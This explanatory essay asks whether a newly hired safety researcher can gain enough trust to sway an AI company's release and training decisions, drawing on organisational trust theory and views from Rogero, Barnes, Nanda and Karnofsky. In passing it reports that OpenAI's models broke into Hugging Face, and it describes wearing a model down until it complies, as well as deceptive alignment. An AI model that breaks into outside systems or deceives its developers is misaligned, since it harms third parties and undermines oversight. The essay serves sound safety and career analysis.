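# Can a new safety hire earn enough trust to influence an AI company's decisions before transformative AI arrives?

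## What decision-making trust is and why time matters

Decision-making trust is the willingness of a company's leaders to change a major decision on a particular person's advice. AI companies, also called labs, train the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. Many people who fear that such models could cause a catastrophe consider joining one of these companies to influence what it does. They would be late entrants, arriving when the company's leaders and their advisers are already in place. Leaders seldom delay a product launch on the advice of someone they met last month. If the company will make its most consequential decisions within a few years, a late entrant may still be earning trust when those decisions are made.

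### What safety staff do and who decides

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), describes several kinds of job that aim to reduce the danger. Technical researchers study how to make models do what people intend (alignment), how to read what goes on inside a model (interpretability) and how a model could contribute to serious harm (threat modelling). Governance staff research and argue for rules. Other employees write and carry out the company's procedures for releasing a model safely. Security staff guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them would have the model.

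Most safety work has value without decision-making trust. A researcher who builds a better test for deception in a model has helped even if the chief executive has never heard of her. In a guide last substantially revised in August 2024, 80,000 Hours advises that hoping to influence a company's decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" for joining, though such influence can be a bonus.

People mostly hope to influence decisions about whether to train a more capable model, whether to release it, and whether to pause either activity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) outlines how the company handles these decisions. Staff test new models for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands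 of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards while it is still in development.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. Its members can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose different terms. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI also says the advisory group cannot "filibuster", meaning the leadership can decide without it.

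OpenAI has since applied these rules to a hard case and begun to revise them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the 2025 text for the details of who decides. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's model Astra as the first to reach the Critical threshold, for cybersecurity. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before employees could use it for practical work and another before the public could. The company had also paused some internal training and held back a further model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The advisory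 group and the board committee kept their roles. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar safety policies, but they may give the final decision to different people.

### Four levels of influence

Suppose a company with OpenAI's 2025 rules hires a researcher, Ruth, to test whether its models help hackers. In her third month, the company is preparing to release a new model. Ruth has found that a patient user can get the model to comply with requests it first refused, and she thinks the company should fix this before releasing it. How much her opinion counts depends on which of four levels of trust she has reached: seeing the evidence, being heard, being deferred to, or deciding.

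Ruth can reach the level of seeing the evidence almost immediately. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, though it may withhold highly sensitive information. Ruth reads the summary and finds no mention of her attack. Nobody has asked for her view, and being able to read the summary doesn't give anyone a reason to ask for it.

Ruth still has to be heard. She can go through her manager or use the company's procedure for raising concerns, which is open to any employee who suspects a violation of the framework or worries about how colleagues are carrying it out. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join such a team writes that someone in the management line is responsible for convincing the relevant people that a safety researcher's work matters, and warns that this does not always work.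 Suppose it works for Ruth. The advisory group hears about the attack and asks for another round of tests. The chief executive reads the new results, considers the launch date and releases the model anyway.

A company can give a person a full hearing and still not follow the advice. Even the advisory group has only a right to be heard, since the leadership may reject its recommendations. High rank does not guarantee influence either. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* describes how many safety-focused employees, some of them extremely senior, left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 after they had pressed their case inside the company and lost confidence that its leaders would give safety enough priority.

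Decision-making trust is the level at which a leader defers to someone's judgment. Ruth has it if the chief executive postpones a release because Ruth thinks it unsafe, when the same warning from a stranger would have changed nothing. Persuasion by evidence is different. If Ruth breaks the model's safeguards in front of the chief executive, who then cancels the launch, the demonstration is the main reason for the decision, and another employee could have given it. Trust matters most when the evidence is ambiguous or too technical for a leader to check in the time available. Release decisions can easily be like this, because tests of a new model leave room for argument about what a determined attacker might still achieve.

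Even then, Ruth lacks the formal authority to decide. The chief executive can defer to her in March and overrule her in June without breaking any rule. People who have that authority may not have examined the evidence closely. According to OpenAI's *update on safety and security practices*, the company's leaders brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The directors, who can together reverse a release, may therefore know less about a particular flaw than Ruth does.

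### The three grounds of trust

No company rule can oblige a chief executive to defer to Ruth, so her influence depends largely on trust. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a widely used account, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions because you expect that person to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. The paper distinguishes trust from cooperation, which need not put anyone at risk. For example, a chief executive can fund Ruth's team, run its tests and praise it in public without risking anything on its judgement.

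Mayer and colleagues propose that a person acts on trust only when it is greater than the risk they perceive in the situation. The trust Ruth needs therefore depends on what she asks for. Rerunning a test takes a day of staff time. Holding back a flagship model could lose the company revenue and its lead over competitors, and a leader who agrees to it on Ruth's word bears that loss if she is wrong. A leader may grant the small request and refuse the large one while holding the same opinion of Ruth. Mayer and colleagues include possible gains as well as losses in perceived risk, so a leader who already fears the model should need less trust in Ruth to agree.

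The article draws on earlier studies to propose a theory that ability, benevolence and integrity make a person seem trustworthy. It proposes an order in which integrity and benevolence come to matter, but it gives no number of months and does not specify when ability matters most. The timings below for a safety researcher are estimates.

Ability means the skills that give a person influence in a specific domain. Ruth can start to show it within weeks by running tests that colleagues can reproduce or finding a flaw that everyone else missed. But Mayer and colleagues argue that ability in one domain may not carry over to another, and that the question "Do you trust them?" should be followed by "to do what?" Skill at attacking models is weak evidence that Ruth can judge whether a company should delay a release, because that judgment also depends on what competitors will do and how quickly engineers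 could improve the safeguards. She can demonstrate that judgment only when the company is deciding on a release, so building a convincing record might take several releases.

Integrity means keeping to principles that the other party finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues expect it to matter most early in a relationship, because a leader can learn about it through observation and from third parties, with little direct contact. Former colleagues can vouch for Ruth before her first day. After that, she can report results that contradict her fears, keep confidential findings confidential, and tell her manager the same thing she tells her friends. But a leader may not accept the principles that safety staff keep to. If he believes that the company must stay ahead of less careful rivals, he may not share Ruth's principle of refusing to compromise on release, and then her consistency will not help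 her earn his trust.

Benevolence is the belief that a person wants to do good to you for reasons other than personal gain. It matters more as the two people continue to deal with each other. It may be the hardest basis for trust for a safety researcher to establish, since leaders can suspect that she joined to stop them. Ruth can counter that suspicion by telling the product team about a flaw while they still have time to fix it, and then helping them fix it. Months of this might win over her manager and the engineers nearby, but the chief executive, several layers up, may have met her only twice. Mayer and colleagues describe trust between one specific person and another, so Ruth cannot assume that leaders higher up will fully share her manager's good opinion of her.

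Serious doubt about any one of these grounds can undermine trust. People also differ in how readily they trust others before they know anything about them, so a hire who reports to a trusting leader starts with an unearned advantage.

Trust also changes with the results of past risks. Mayer and colleagues propose that when a leader takes a risk on someone and it turns out well, the leader thinks better of that person's ability, benevolence or integrity the next time. Safety advice builds little trust this way. If the company delays a model at Ruth's request and no disaster follows, nobody can easily tell whether she prevented one or wasted a month. The delay has also used up some of her political capital, the goodwill a person can draw on to make unwelcome requests before colleagues stop listening.

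### Seniority, track record and personal trust

Influence at an AI company can come from seniority, a track record or personal trust. Seniority is formal rank, which a company can grant quickly. A track record is past work and judgements that other people can check. Personal trust is between a particular leader and a particular adviser, and often covers only some subjects.

People often have rank, a track record or the trust of leaders without having all three. A company might hire a well-known professor to run its safety research. She arrives with rank and a track record, but the chief executive does not yet know how she behaves when a launch is going badly. An engineer from the founding team might have no title or publications and still be the person the chief executive calls before a difficult decision. A researcher lower in the company may have correctly predicted three failures in a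 row and earned her team's great respect without any leader noticing.

A newcomer's main asset is outside standing, the reputation she earned elsewhere. It can be evidence of her ability, and of her integrity if people the leaders respect will vouch for her. It is much weaker evidence of benevolence, which is about how she feels toward these particular leaders, and which they have to judge largely from their own dealings with her. Outside standing is part of her career capital, the skills, contacts and credentials that make later work more effective. A job at an AI company can add to that capital even if she never changes a decision there.

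Seniority may depend on personal trust. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the leadership appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them, so an adviser who loses the leaders' confidence can also lose the seat. Reorganisations can also remove a position. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Personal trust is not permanent either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor whose skills stay the same but seem less useful after top management's philosophy changes. An adviser who has spent two years earning one chief executive's trust may have to start again with the next.

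### Short timelines

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, and many forecasters treat the automation of AI research as the sign that it has arrived. People with short timelines believe it is likely within a few years. This matters to a new hire because she has to earn trust before the company makes its most important decisions. The time to trust is the number of months from her first day until she has decision-making trust. The decision window is the period in which the company makes the decisions that matter most for the outcome. Suppose Ruth needs 30 months to earn trust. If the window closes 48 months after she starts, she has 18 months in which her advice can change a major decision. If it closes after 24 months, she has none, however good her advice is. The window may close before transformative AI arrives, because a company has to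 choose what to train and which safeguards to build well before it sees the result.

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what a newcomer can achieve. Some think it is too late because the leaders have already chosen whom they listen to, and a newcomer will not join that group before the important decisions are made. Others think a newcomer with the right skills and reputation can become a trusted adviser soon enough. Still others think newcomers can influence decisions without being trusted themselves, for instance by producing evidence that more established colleagues take to the leadership.

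## The case that it is too late for new hires

Joe Rogero, a former reliability engineer, works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. He always says no when software engineers ask him whether they should work at a frontier AI company. Most of the reasons he gave in his June 2025 essay *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* concern the harm he thinks these companies do. He also claims that no individual who enters the field now will be in a good enough position to slow the development of superhuman AI from inside a company. He finds this so obvious that he admits he struggles to make the opposite case well.

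Holden Karnofsky argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that for many people a job at an AI company like Anthropic is the best way to steer AI. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in it through his wife, the company's president.

### Access and seniority

Companies worry about leaks, so Rogero expects them to reserve their most important information for senior researchers and to restrict it further as the stakes rise. He makes this point about employees who hope to warn the public, but it applies just as well to those who hope to advise their leaders. Suppose Ruth's company lets only forty people know about its next model until a month before release. By the time she starts testing it, those forty have been arguing for half a year about what to do with it.

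OpenAI's 2025 rules would let Ruth request a summary of test results, which is more access than Rogero forecasts, but the exception for highly sensitive information could grow as the models become more dangerous. Rogero offers no evidence that companies have already tightened access in this way.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, said that colleagues may also leave a person out of a project because they expect her to be annoying about it. Barnes cited the history of nuclear weapons, in which she thinks officials used secrecy and personnel restrictions to silence scientists with safety or ethical concerns, including the physicist Leo Szilard. She believes that AI companies have begun to do the same, though the one case she named was a dismissal whose details she said she did not know. If she is right, safety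 staff have a problem that other newcomers do not, because Ruth could be shut out for her opinions as well as for being junior.

Rogero points out that safety-conscious people founded most of these companies, and that some of them have neither left nor given in to industry pressure. Some employees say privately that they would raise the alarm if they saw an imminent danger. Rogero thinks a newcomer is unlikely to get more access than they have, so somebody better placed could probably tell the world or the chief executive anything Ruth could, and do it sooner.

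By his account, these veterans are themselves in a weak position. Many of OpenAI's safety-focused employees have left, and the rest have limited professional capital, which they must use carefully to keep their jobs. If someone with years of goodwill can make only a few unwelcome requests, Ruth can presumably make fewer.

But Ruth can be useful without outranking the veterans. A chief executive may take a warning more seriously when a second person has reached it independently. Veterans also leave, and somebody replaces them. Rogero says the companies have high turnover and chaotic team structures, which he counts against joining one in order to learn. For someone seeking trust, turnover opens senior posts, but it can also take away the manager who was about to vouch for her.

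### Four conditions for steering a company

To steer a company from inside, Rogero argues, a person would have to do four things:

- secure a position of influence in an organisation already committed to going faster;
- avoid being captured, that is, coming to share the organisation's outlook;
- push the whole organisation against its economic incentives;
- withstand the backlash for long enough to make a difference.

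Capture is hard to guard against because the person it happens to may experience it as learning. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted for its careers guide warned that the people around employees change their minds for reasons the employees would not endorse. The organization considers a complete reversal of someone's views unlikely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. Barnes is more pessimistic. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that the Nazis would get the bomb first, and she notes that very few left when that reason disappeared. Joseph Rotblat was one of the few who left. Employees of an AI company may also own shares in it, which gives them another reason to stay.

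Rogero's argument depends most on the third condition. A company that stops to make its models safer may lose investors to a rival that carries on, so an adviser who recommends stopping is asking the leaders to risk the business. They might agree once, but to keep agreeing month after month, they would have to think the danger was worse than falling behind.

The chance of meeting all four conditions is the product of the chances of meeting each one, given that the earlier ones have been met. Rogero gives no figures, and the ones here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose Ruth has a 30 per cent chance of reaching a position of influence. If she does, she has a 60 per cent chance of keeping her own judgement, then a 20 per cent chance of moving the company against its incentives, then a 50 per cent chance of surviving the backlash. Her chance of steering the company is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2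 × 0.5, or 1.8 per cent. Even with a 70 per cent chance at every step, she would fail about three times in four.

The result depends heavily on how the conditions affect one another. If Ruth has risen to a senior post while openly disagreeing with her bosses, she is probably good at office politics, and her chances at the last two steps should be better than an average employee's. Raising them to 40 and 70 per cent gives her an overall chance of about 5 per cent. But the company may promote the people who have stopped objecting. In that case reaching the post is a sign of capture, and cutting the original 60 per cent to 30 gives an overall chance of 0.9 per cent. Barnes gives some support to this second possibility. She thinks the companies select moderately against applicants with very strong principles, though she concedes that this is often reasonable because such people can be hard to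 work with.

Only the first of these conditions has much to do with when a person joined. Incentives affect founders and new hires alike, and someone who arrived early has had longer to be captured by them. Rogero says of the attempt to steer companies from inside that "this game was already played, and the incentives won", and the people who lost it had a head start of years. He is claiming both that newcomers are behind and that insiders generally lose, and more time would help only with the first problem. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, 80,000 Hours founder Ben Todd argues that there is still time to position oneself for impact under all but the most extreme short-timeline views. This answers the first claim, but someone who accepts the second could agree with Todd about the timing and still expect Ruth to fail.

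### Persuasion as a separate skill

80,000 Hours reaches a milder conclusion. In its guide, it warmly recommends some jobs at AI companies, though in September 2026 it still advised against joining mainly for the influence. According to the guide, an employee who sees something harmful can organise internal complaints, blow the whistle or resign, but in many cases this will make no difference or will backfire. 80,000 Hours thinks an employee is somewhat more likely to succeed by gradually becoming part of an organisation's conscience, especially at a smaller company.

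The guide also says that a well-meaning employee can do damage by arguing badly for caution, because her colleagues may conclude that the arguments themselves are bad. Suppose Ruth spends her first month circulating a long memo about human extinction, and the product engineers find it unconvincing. The next person to raise the subject will have a harder time, even with a better memo. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests that an employee spend almost all her working time doing her job well, because colleagues take criticism far more seriously from a high performer. This advice is sensible, but it delays Ruth's influence, since she must first perform well and then wait for people to notice.

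Barnes doubts that most technical people should join AI companies to change their colleagues' beliefs. She said the record of those who have tried "looks pretty bad". Many gave up and left, and she thinks it went well for only a small minority. She makes an exception for people whose main strength is "institutional politicking" and who intend to spend most of their working time on it.

Barnes describes what this involves in METR's own dealings with the companies. To get better access to a model, somebody has to make the request very clear, take it up the chain of command, and gather support from several people along the way. METR had done little of this by early 2025 because it lacked staff with the talent for it. The work takes time and requires no knowledge of how models work. If Ruth spends two days a week on it, she has three left for the model tests that gave people a reason to listen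 to her. Barnes's example of a poor match is an introverted technical person who plans to influence the company for the better but in practice writes code for eight hours a day.

A new hire might also persuade a whole team to accept her estimate of the danger without changing what they work on. When Barnes worked at OpenAI, many of her colleagues would, if asked the right series of questions, put the probability that their work would kill everyone at 10 or 20 per cent, but she said the number "wasn't really connecting".

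Barnes is giving her impression of events she lived through, and nobody has counted the cases. Her impression could be too pessimistic, because a public resignation is easier to notice than a quiet conversation that led a manager to add a safeguard. She also runs an organisation that competes with the companies for staff. But she has worked both inside and outside the companies, and she still wants a few committed people inside each one to put safeguards into practice and report serious misconduct. She objects to seeking influence as a general plan for people who are good at something else.

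### Decisions smaller than slowing the field

Rogero's conclusion is about slowing the development of superhuman AI, and one company may have little effect on that. He compares the companies to drivers and says that the most reckless one sets the pace. If Ruth persuaded her company to stop for six months and its rivals carried on, superhuman AI might arrive just as soon.

She may still be able to change some decisions. Her company can fix the attack she found before it releases the model, whatever its rivals do. It can also have someone read a sample of the model's written reasoning to see whether the model is planning to deceive its users, a check so basic that Barnes worries companies will neglect it. Barnes thinks people exaggerate how much companies' unwillingness prevents measures like these, when often nobody has done the work of making them easy to adopt.

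All four of Rogero's conditions are easier to meet for a request of this size. Ruth needs a product manager to listen to her, and the company loses perhaps two weeks of sales. If her chances on the four conditions are 60, 80, 50 and 90 per cent, which are again invented figures, her chance of meeting all four is about 22 per cent, twelve times the figure for steering the company.

A small decision may also do little good. Rogero believes that no company is on track to solve the hard problems of making superhuman AI safe, and a two-week delay to fix one flaw would not change his mind. Barnes puts more value on modest measures. She now thinks it may be better to focus on the most basic precautions, which might lower the risk of disaster from roughly 30 per cent to 20, than to design the procedures that a properly careful world would demand. How much Ruth loses by being unable to slow the field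 depends largely on which of them is right.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 to pause some training and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra are also some evidence that a leading company can wait despite commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence that advisers, let alone new ones, have influence, because the company acted after the Hugging Face break-in, and an event like that may persuade leaders who had ignored their advisers.

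Rogero said another writer's piece had made him somewhat more favourable to having at least a few competent, safety-conscious people at the major companies, so that the safety movement can still see some of what happens there if secrecy grows. He sees the main benefit as a single well-placed whistleblower who could warn the public of an obvious and immediate threat. But he thought that one more researcher should probably not go to Anthropic.

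### A very small change in the odds

Some critics of the essay grant that one employee's effect would be tiny but argue that it could still justify a career. Suppose the companies have a 20 per cent chance of building superhuman AI that is safe, and Ruth raises it to 20.01 per cent. If failure would kill all eight billion people alive, that increase would save 800,000 lives on average, and few other jobs come close to that.

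This argument depends heavily on the figure of 20 per cent. If the companies have that chance of success, Ruth has to improve it by one part in 2,000. Someone who thinks the chance is only 0.1 per cent would need to believe that she could improve it by a tenth, which is a lot to expect of one researcher. Rogero is pessimistic about the companies, so he doubts the small gain as well as the large one.

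The reply also assumes that she does no harm of the same size. Safety research can make models more useful, which brings in money to build the next ones. If researchers elsewhere would probably solve the problem given enough years, giving them even slightly less time could cancel the 0.01 points she gained. The critics answer that the benefit of safety work at a company far outweighs any speed-up it causes. Neither side has measured either quantity, and an effect of one in ten thousand is too small to observe. Rogero writes that people rarely know enough to do such a calculation correctly for a real decision, though he accepts it as an ideal that can warn of a bad trade.

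If we count only the effect Ruth would have by steering the company, and she has a 1.8 per cent chance of doing so, she would have to raise the odds of a good outcome by about 0.56 percentage points when she succeeded for her average effect to be 0.01 points. That is not absurd for someone who could stop a dangerous training run. But this calculation leaves out the effect of her work in the other 98 per cent of cases, when she is an ordinary employee helping the company along.

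The critics' reply does not depend on her influencing the company's decisions, because a better method for detecting deception in models could provide the 0.01 points by itself. It is therefore a reason to consider the job, if its assumptions hold and she could not do more good elsewhere. It does not settle whether the chief executive would ever take her advice.

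## The case that a newcomer can become a trusted adviser in time

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies what goes on inside AI models. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a technical employee can have a lot of impact by earning the trust of key decision makers. He described this person as a neutral adviser who knows the subject well, understands safety and isn't ideological about it. He gave the example of his own manager, Rohin Shah, and said he thinks Shah has moved DeepMind in safer directions largely by being this kind of adviser.

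### Finding the people who decide

Nanda argues that nobody can run an organisation of more than about 1,000 people as if it had a single decision maker. Leaders delegate to people who are busy and have advisers of their own. A decision moves up to more senior people if it is important or staff disagree about it.

Ruth may therefore not need the chief executive's trust. If a product director decides how much testing a model gets, his trust is enough for that decision, and she might see him every week. She needs someone higher up only when the two of them can't agree or the stakes are too high for him to make the decision, as they unfortunately are when the question is whether to hold back a flagship model.

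Once she knows who decides, she has to become known as competent and thoughtful, so that they start asking for her advice. Nanda says this requires understanding how a bureaucracy works, but not necessarily playing politics. She may also find more openings than she expects. Nanda now thinks he was badly wrong to assume that somebody was already working on any safety measure that made money, and that nobody would allow one that didn't. People are busy, and companies generally employ nobody to search for neglected improvements, so many useful measures that no one opposes will go undone for a long time unless a safety team takes them up. A newcomer who finds one can help her colleagues before she has to ask them for anything difficult.

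### Why calibrated warnings build trust faster

Nanda wants DeepMind's safety team to say when something is scaremongering and to describe a somewhat worrying result as somewhat worrying. He thinks leaders will otherwise ignore the team when something serious happens. Some people who work on safety believe instead that nobody will listen unless they make everything sound dangerous.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose one new model in ten has a serious flaw. If an adviser warns about all ten, the chief executive learns nothing from her warnings, because each model still has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed. If she warns about only two, and one of them is the flawed model, that chance rises to 50 per cent for each model she warns about. He can reasonably act on those warnings, since he would delay two launches instead of ten. He can also judge her sooner. After five releases, the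 adviser who always warns will usually have raised at least four false alarms, compared with at most one for the selective adviser.

Good calibration can also counter the suspicion that a safety researcher joined to stop the company. If Ruth tells the product team that an alarming news story about their model is wrong, she gives up an argument that would have helped her side. She can do this in her first month, and Mayer and colleagues argue that integrity matters most to trust early in a relationship.

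Nanda is similarly careful about his own authority. He refuses to say in public how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, or when he expects human-level AI, because people give too much weight to a prominent person's estimates. He points out that being good at interpretability doesn't make him a good forecaster.

But leaders can reward calibration only if they find out which warnings were right, and they often don't find out. They may also mistake agreement for neutrality. If they thank Ruth every time she calls a fear exaggerated, she has a reason to find the next fear exaggerated too. Nanda admits it takes him active effort to hold a view very different from the views of people around him. And someone who believes the next model could kill everyone can't sound moderate without being dishonest, so leaders may dismiss her as ideological even if she is right.

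### What the route costs in research time

Nanda says becoming an adviser involves "a lot of time spent not doing research", but he doesn't say how much. If Ruth spends one day a week on it and needs 30 months to earn trust, she gives up six months of research. At two days a week, she gives up a year. Her research is also her best evidence of ability, so beyond some point, more meetings would make earning trust take longer.

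A newcomer spends some of this time learning what makes a safety measure usable. Nanda says the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care about four things: whether the measure solves a problem that matters to them, whether it makes the model worse, how much it costs to run, and how hard it is to build into the existing system. Academic researchers often miss the side effects. Suppose Ruth proposes a monitor that blocks requests for help with cybercrime. If the model receives 100 million harmless requests a day and the monitor wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it blocks 100,000 harmless requests a day.

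How hard it is to build something in can be just as surprising. Strengthening a concept such as "be ethical" inside a model takes very little computation, but engineers would have to change code that many other teams use, and those teams may resist. A separate program that only reads the model's output is easier to get accepted. If Ruth has worked this out in advance, the product director can check most of her case himself and has to take less on trust.

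Nanda partly shares Barnes's doubts about technical people who join a company to influence its decisions. He thinks that joining because you care about safety is probably better than nothing, but that people do much better with a plan.

### Managed crises

People who want a policy changed often have to wait for a crisis. Nanda would rather have the solution ready beforehand, because engineers rushing to fix a problem that blocks a launch tend to produce a shallower one. He likes safety frameworks such as DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because he thinks they create "managed crises", which bring the urgency of a crisis without the harm.

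Companies that manage a crisis well start preparing long before it feels urgent. Like OpenAI, DeepMind sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and tests its models against them. It also sets an earlier warning level. When a model reaches that level, leaders know they will probably need safeguards soon, and they become much more interested in the people who can build them.

Nanda's example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that reached the early warning level for helping people carry out cyberattacks. He says this created a lot of energy for developing safeguards before any model became dangerous without them. His team also has enough freedom to start on a problem six or twelve months before the rest of the company sees that it is urgent. With that freedom, Ruth could spend the spring on a defence nobody had asked for and be the person with a working version in the autumn.

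By contrast, the Hugging Face break-in was the kind of crisis Nanda hopes to avoid.

A managed crisis might reduce the amount of trust Ruth needs, because the company has already promised to act when a model reaches a certain warning level, and its leaders only have to trust her advice on how to act. It can also show whether she was right, which a delayed launch seldom does. If Ruth writes in March that the next model will reach the cyber warning level, the tests will show by summer whether it does. A company that releases a major model every four months would give her three chances a year to make such a prediction.

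Leaders in a hurry still tend to call people they know. When the warning comes, the product director will probably ask the head of safety for names. If Ruth has been there for a month, hers won't be among them. If she has been there for nine months and the head of safety has seen her prototype, she may be explaining it to senior leaders that week, perhaps a year before she would otherwise have met them. Such a moment can therefore help a newcomer earn trust sooner if somebody senior already knows her work, but it does little for anyone else. Nanda doesn't say whether any newcomer gained influence from the Gemini episode.

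People who trust Ruth to defend against hackers may not trust her views on delaying a launch, so she might do better to help write the thresholds. DeepMind's framework now covers deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developers'. Nanda expects that risks that are now mostly theoretical will become easier to add as the evidence for them grows. Leaders give up little by agreeing to a threshold that no model is close to reaching, so a newcomer needs less trust to propose one than to stop a launch.

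### Karnofsky's case for joining

Holden Karnofsky's argument for working at an AI company is mainly about what such a company can do. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview published in October 2025, he said he was "not exactly a neutral party", given his marriage to Anthropic's president. This was part of his reason for joining Anthropic, because a nonprofit's strength is its neutrality and he thought people would rightly not see him as neutral wherever he worked. He doesn't think everyone who cares about AI safety should work at Anthropic.

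He described three ways of reducing risk that work much better for a company with some of the most powerful or popular models. It can make safety measures so cheap and practical that its competitors adopt them. It can attract staff by being responsible, which pushes competitors to become more responsible too. It can also study how its own models behave and publish the results. As an example of the first, he gave Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it harder for users to trick a model into giving dangerous help. He said they took a good deal of effort to get working and even more to make cheap.

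Measures that use little computing power also suit a newcomer who has earned little trust. The company's leaders have to be confident that Ruth is right before they give her safeguard 5 per cent of their computing power, but they can try it without that confidence if she gets it down to 0.1 per cent.

Karnofsky told Wiblin that campaigners for farm animals had far more success asking food companies for cage-free eggs than seeking new laws, because the companies could agree at little cost. He thought the companies had kept perhaps half or more of their pledges. But the campaigners were outsiders, so the comparison supports asking companies for low-cost changes more than it supports taking a job at one.

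He also answers the worry that safety-minded employees speed up a dangerous race. He expects that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining developers want to win and would take the investment and much of the talent. He has an obvious interest in believing this. Even if he is right, it shows only that Ruth would do little harm by joining, and the leaders could still ignore her.

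His own job is modest evidence that an adviser doesn't have to hide alarming views. Six months after joining Anthropic, he was advising the company on how to prepare for the risks of advanced AI. He says he constantly tells people that the situation is terrifying, but that this doesn't seem to have much effect. Few newcomers have his advantages, since he had already run a major foundation and is married to Anthropic's president.

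### Promotion in a fast-growing company

Nanda says that someone who enters a fast-growing startup or research field can become one of its most experienced people very quickly, for reasons that have little to do with talent. AI companies are growing. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, compared with roughly 940 when 2024 ended, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which took the figures from the company's filing for its stock market listing. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report that Reuters could not verify, covered in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, warns that press reports of AI companies' staff numbers can be months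 out of date.

At most 940 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have worked there since the end of 2024. After 21 months, someone who joined that December had been there longer than at least 82 per cent of her colleagues. That makes her an obvious candidate if the company needs managers who know how it works.

A person who joins now benefits less from this. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* describes a year in which Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300. Anyone who arrived by the end of that year was among the first 300 employees, a group equal to about 6 per cent of today's workforce. Anthropic would have to grow to more than 90,000 people for employee number 5,301 to be proportionally as early.

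Growth also adds layers of management between a newcomer and the chief executive, but slowly. If every manager supervised eight people, a company of 940 would need four layers below the chief executive, and a company of 5,300 would need five. Competition for the chief executive's attention is the bigger problem, because he has more than five times as many employees and no more hours in the week. Most won't offer advice on safety, but they will bring him other urgent matters.

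Promotion may not take Ruth into the group with the final say either. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that any four can decide an ordinary issue. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects them to run the company more or less indefinitely. But if Ruth earns a founder's trust, she is less likely to have to start again under new leaders.

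### How few people work this way

Nanda himself raises the main objection to the trusted-adviser route. He told Wiblin that the vast majority of people who have an impact on safety at DeepMind are neither skilled at navigating the organisation nor widely respected experts who advise its leaders. A few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and most of the others do research and engineering that supports them.

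The success rate among people who try to become trusted advisers could be much higher than the small number of advisers suggests, because many researchers would rather do research. Suppose a safety department has 100 people and five of them are trusted advisers. If only ten people ever wanted the role, half of them got it, but if 50 did, only one in ten succeeded.

It does suggest that there is room for only a few advisers. A leader who already has three good advisers on safety has little reason to look for a fourth, however able Ruth is. She might find less competition at a company that cares less about safety, but its leaders would also be less inclined to listen. Nanda thinks some people can have a big impact at such a company and many others largely won't. He recommends it to people who have experience getting things done in organisations, make their own opportunities, think independently,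 and can work happily with colleagues they disagree with about important things.

A newcomer at any company probably has the best chance of becoming a trusted adviser on a danger that the leaders have only just begun to worry about, because nobody there has years of experience with it. If Ruth becomes the specialist on that danger before a model reaches the warning level, the director responsible could rely on her within a year or two. Persuading a chief executive to hold back a flagship model is much harder. Nanda's evidence that an adviser can gain that much influence is the example of Shah, who was already senior. Nanda also reports directly to Shah, so he has reasons to praise him.

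## The case that newcomers can matter without being trusted themselves

Ruth could influence the chief executive without earning his trust if someone he trusts uses her work. She could also join a handful of colleagues in making requests too small to be worth refusing, or sign a letter with a thousand other employees. She could do any of this in her first year, long before she could become a trusted adviser.

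### Supplying the people leaders already trust

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that most people who improve safety at DeepMind support the few senior colleagues who deal with the rest of the company. A researcher can invent a technique, show that it works, make it cheaper, or gather evidence that it has no serious side effects. An engineer can write the code that puts it into practice.

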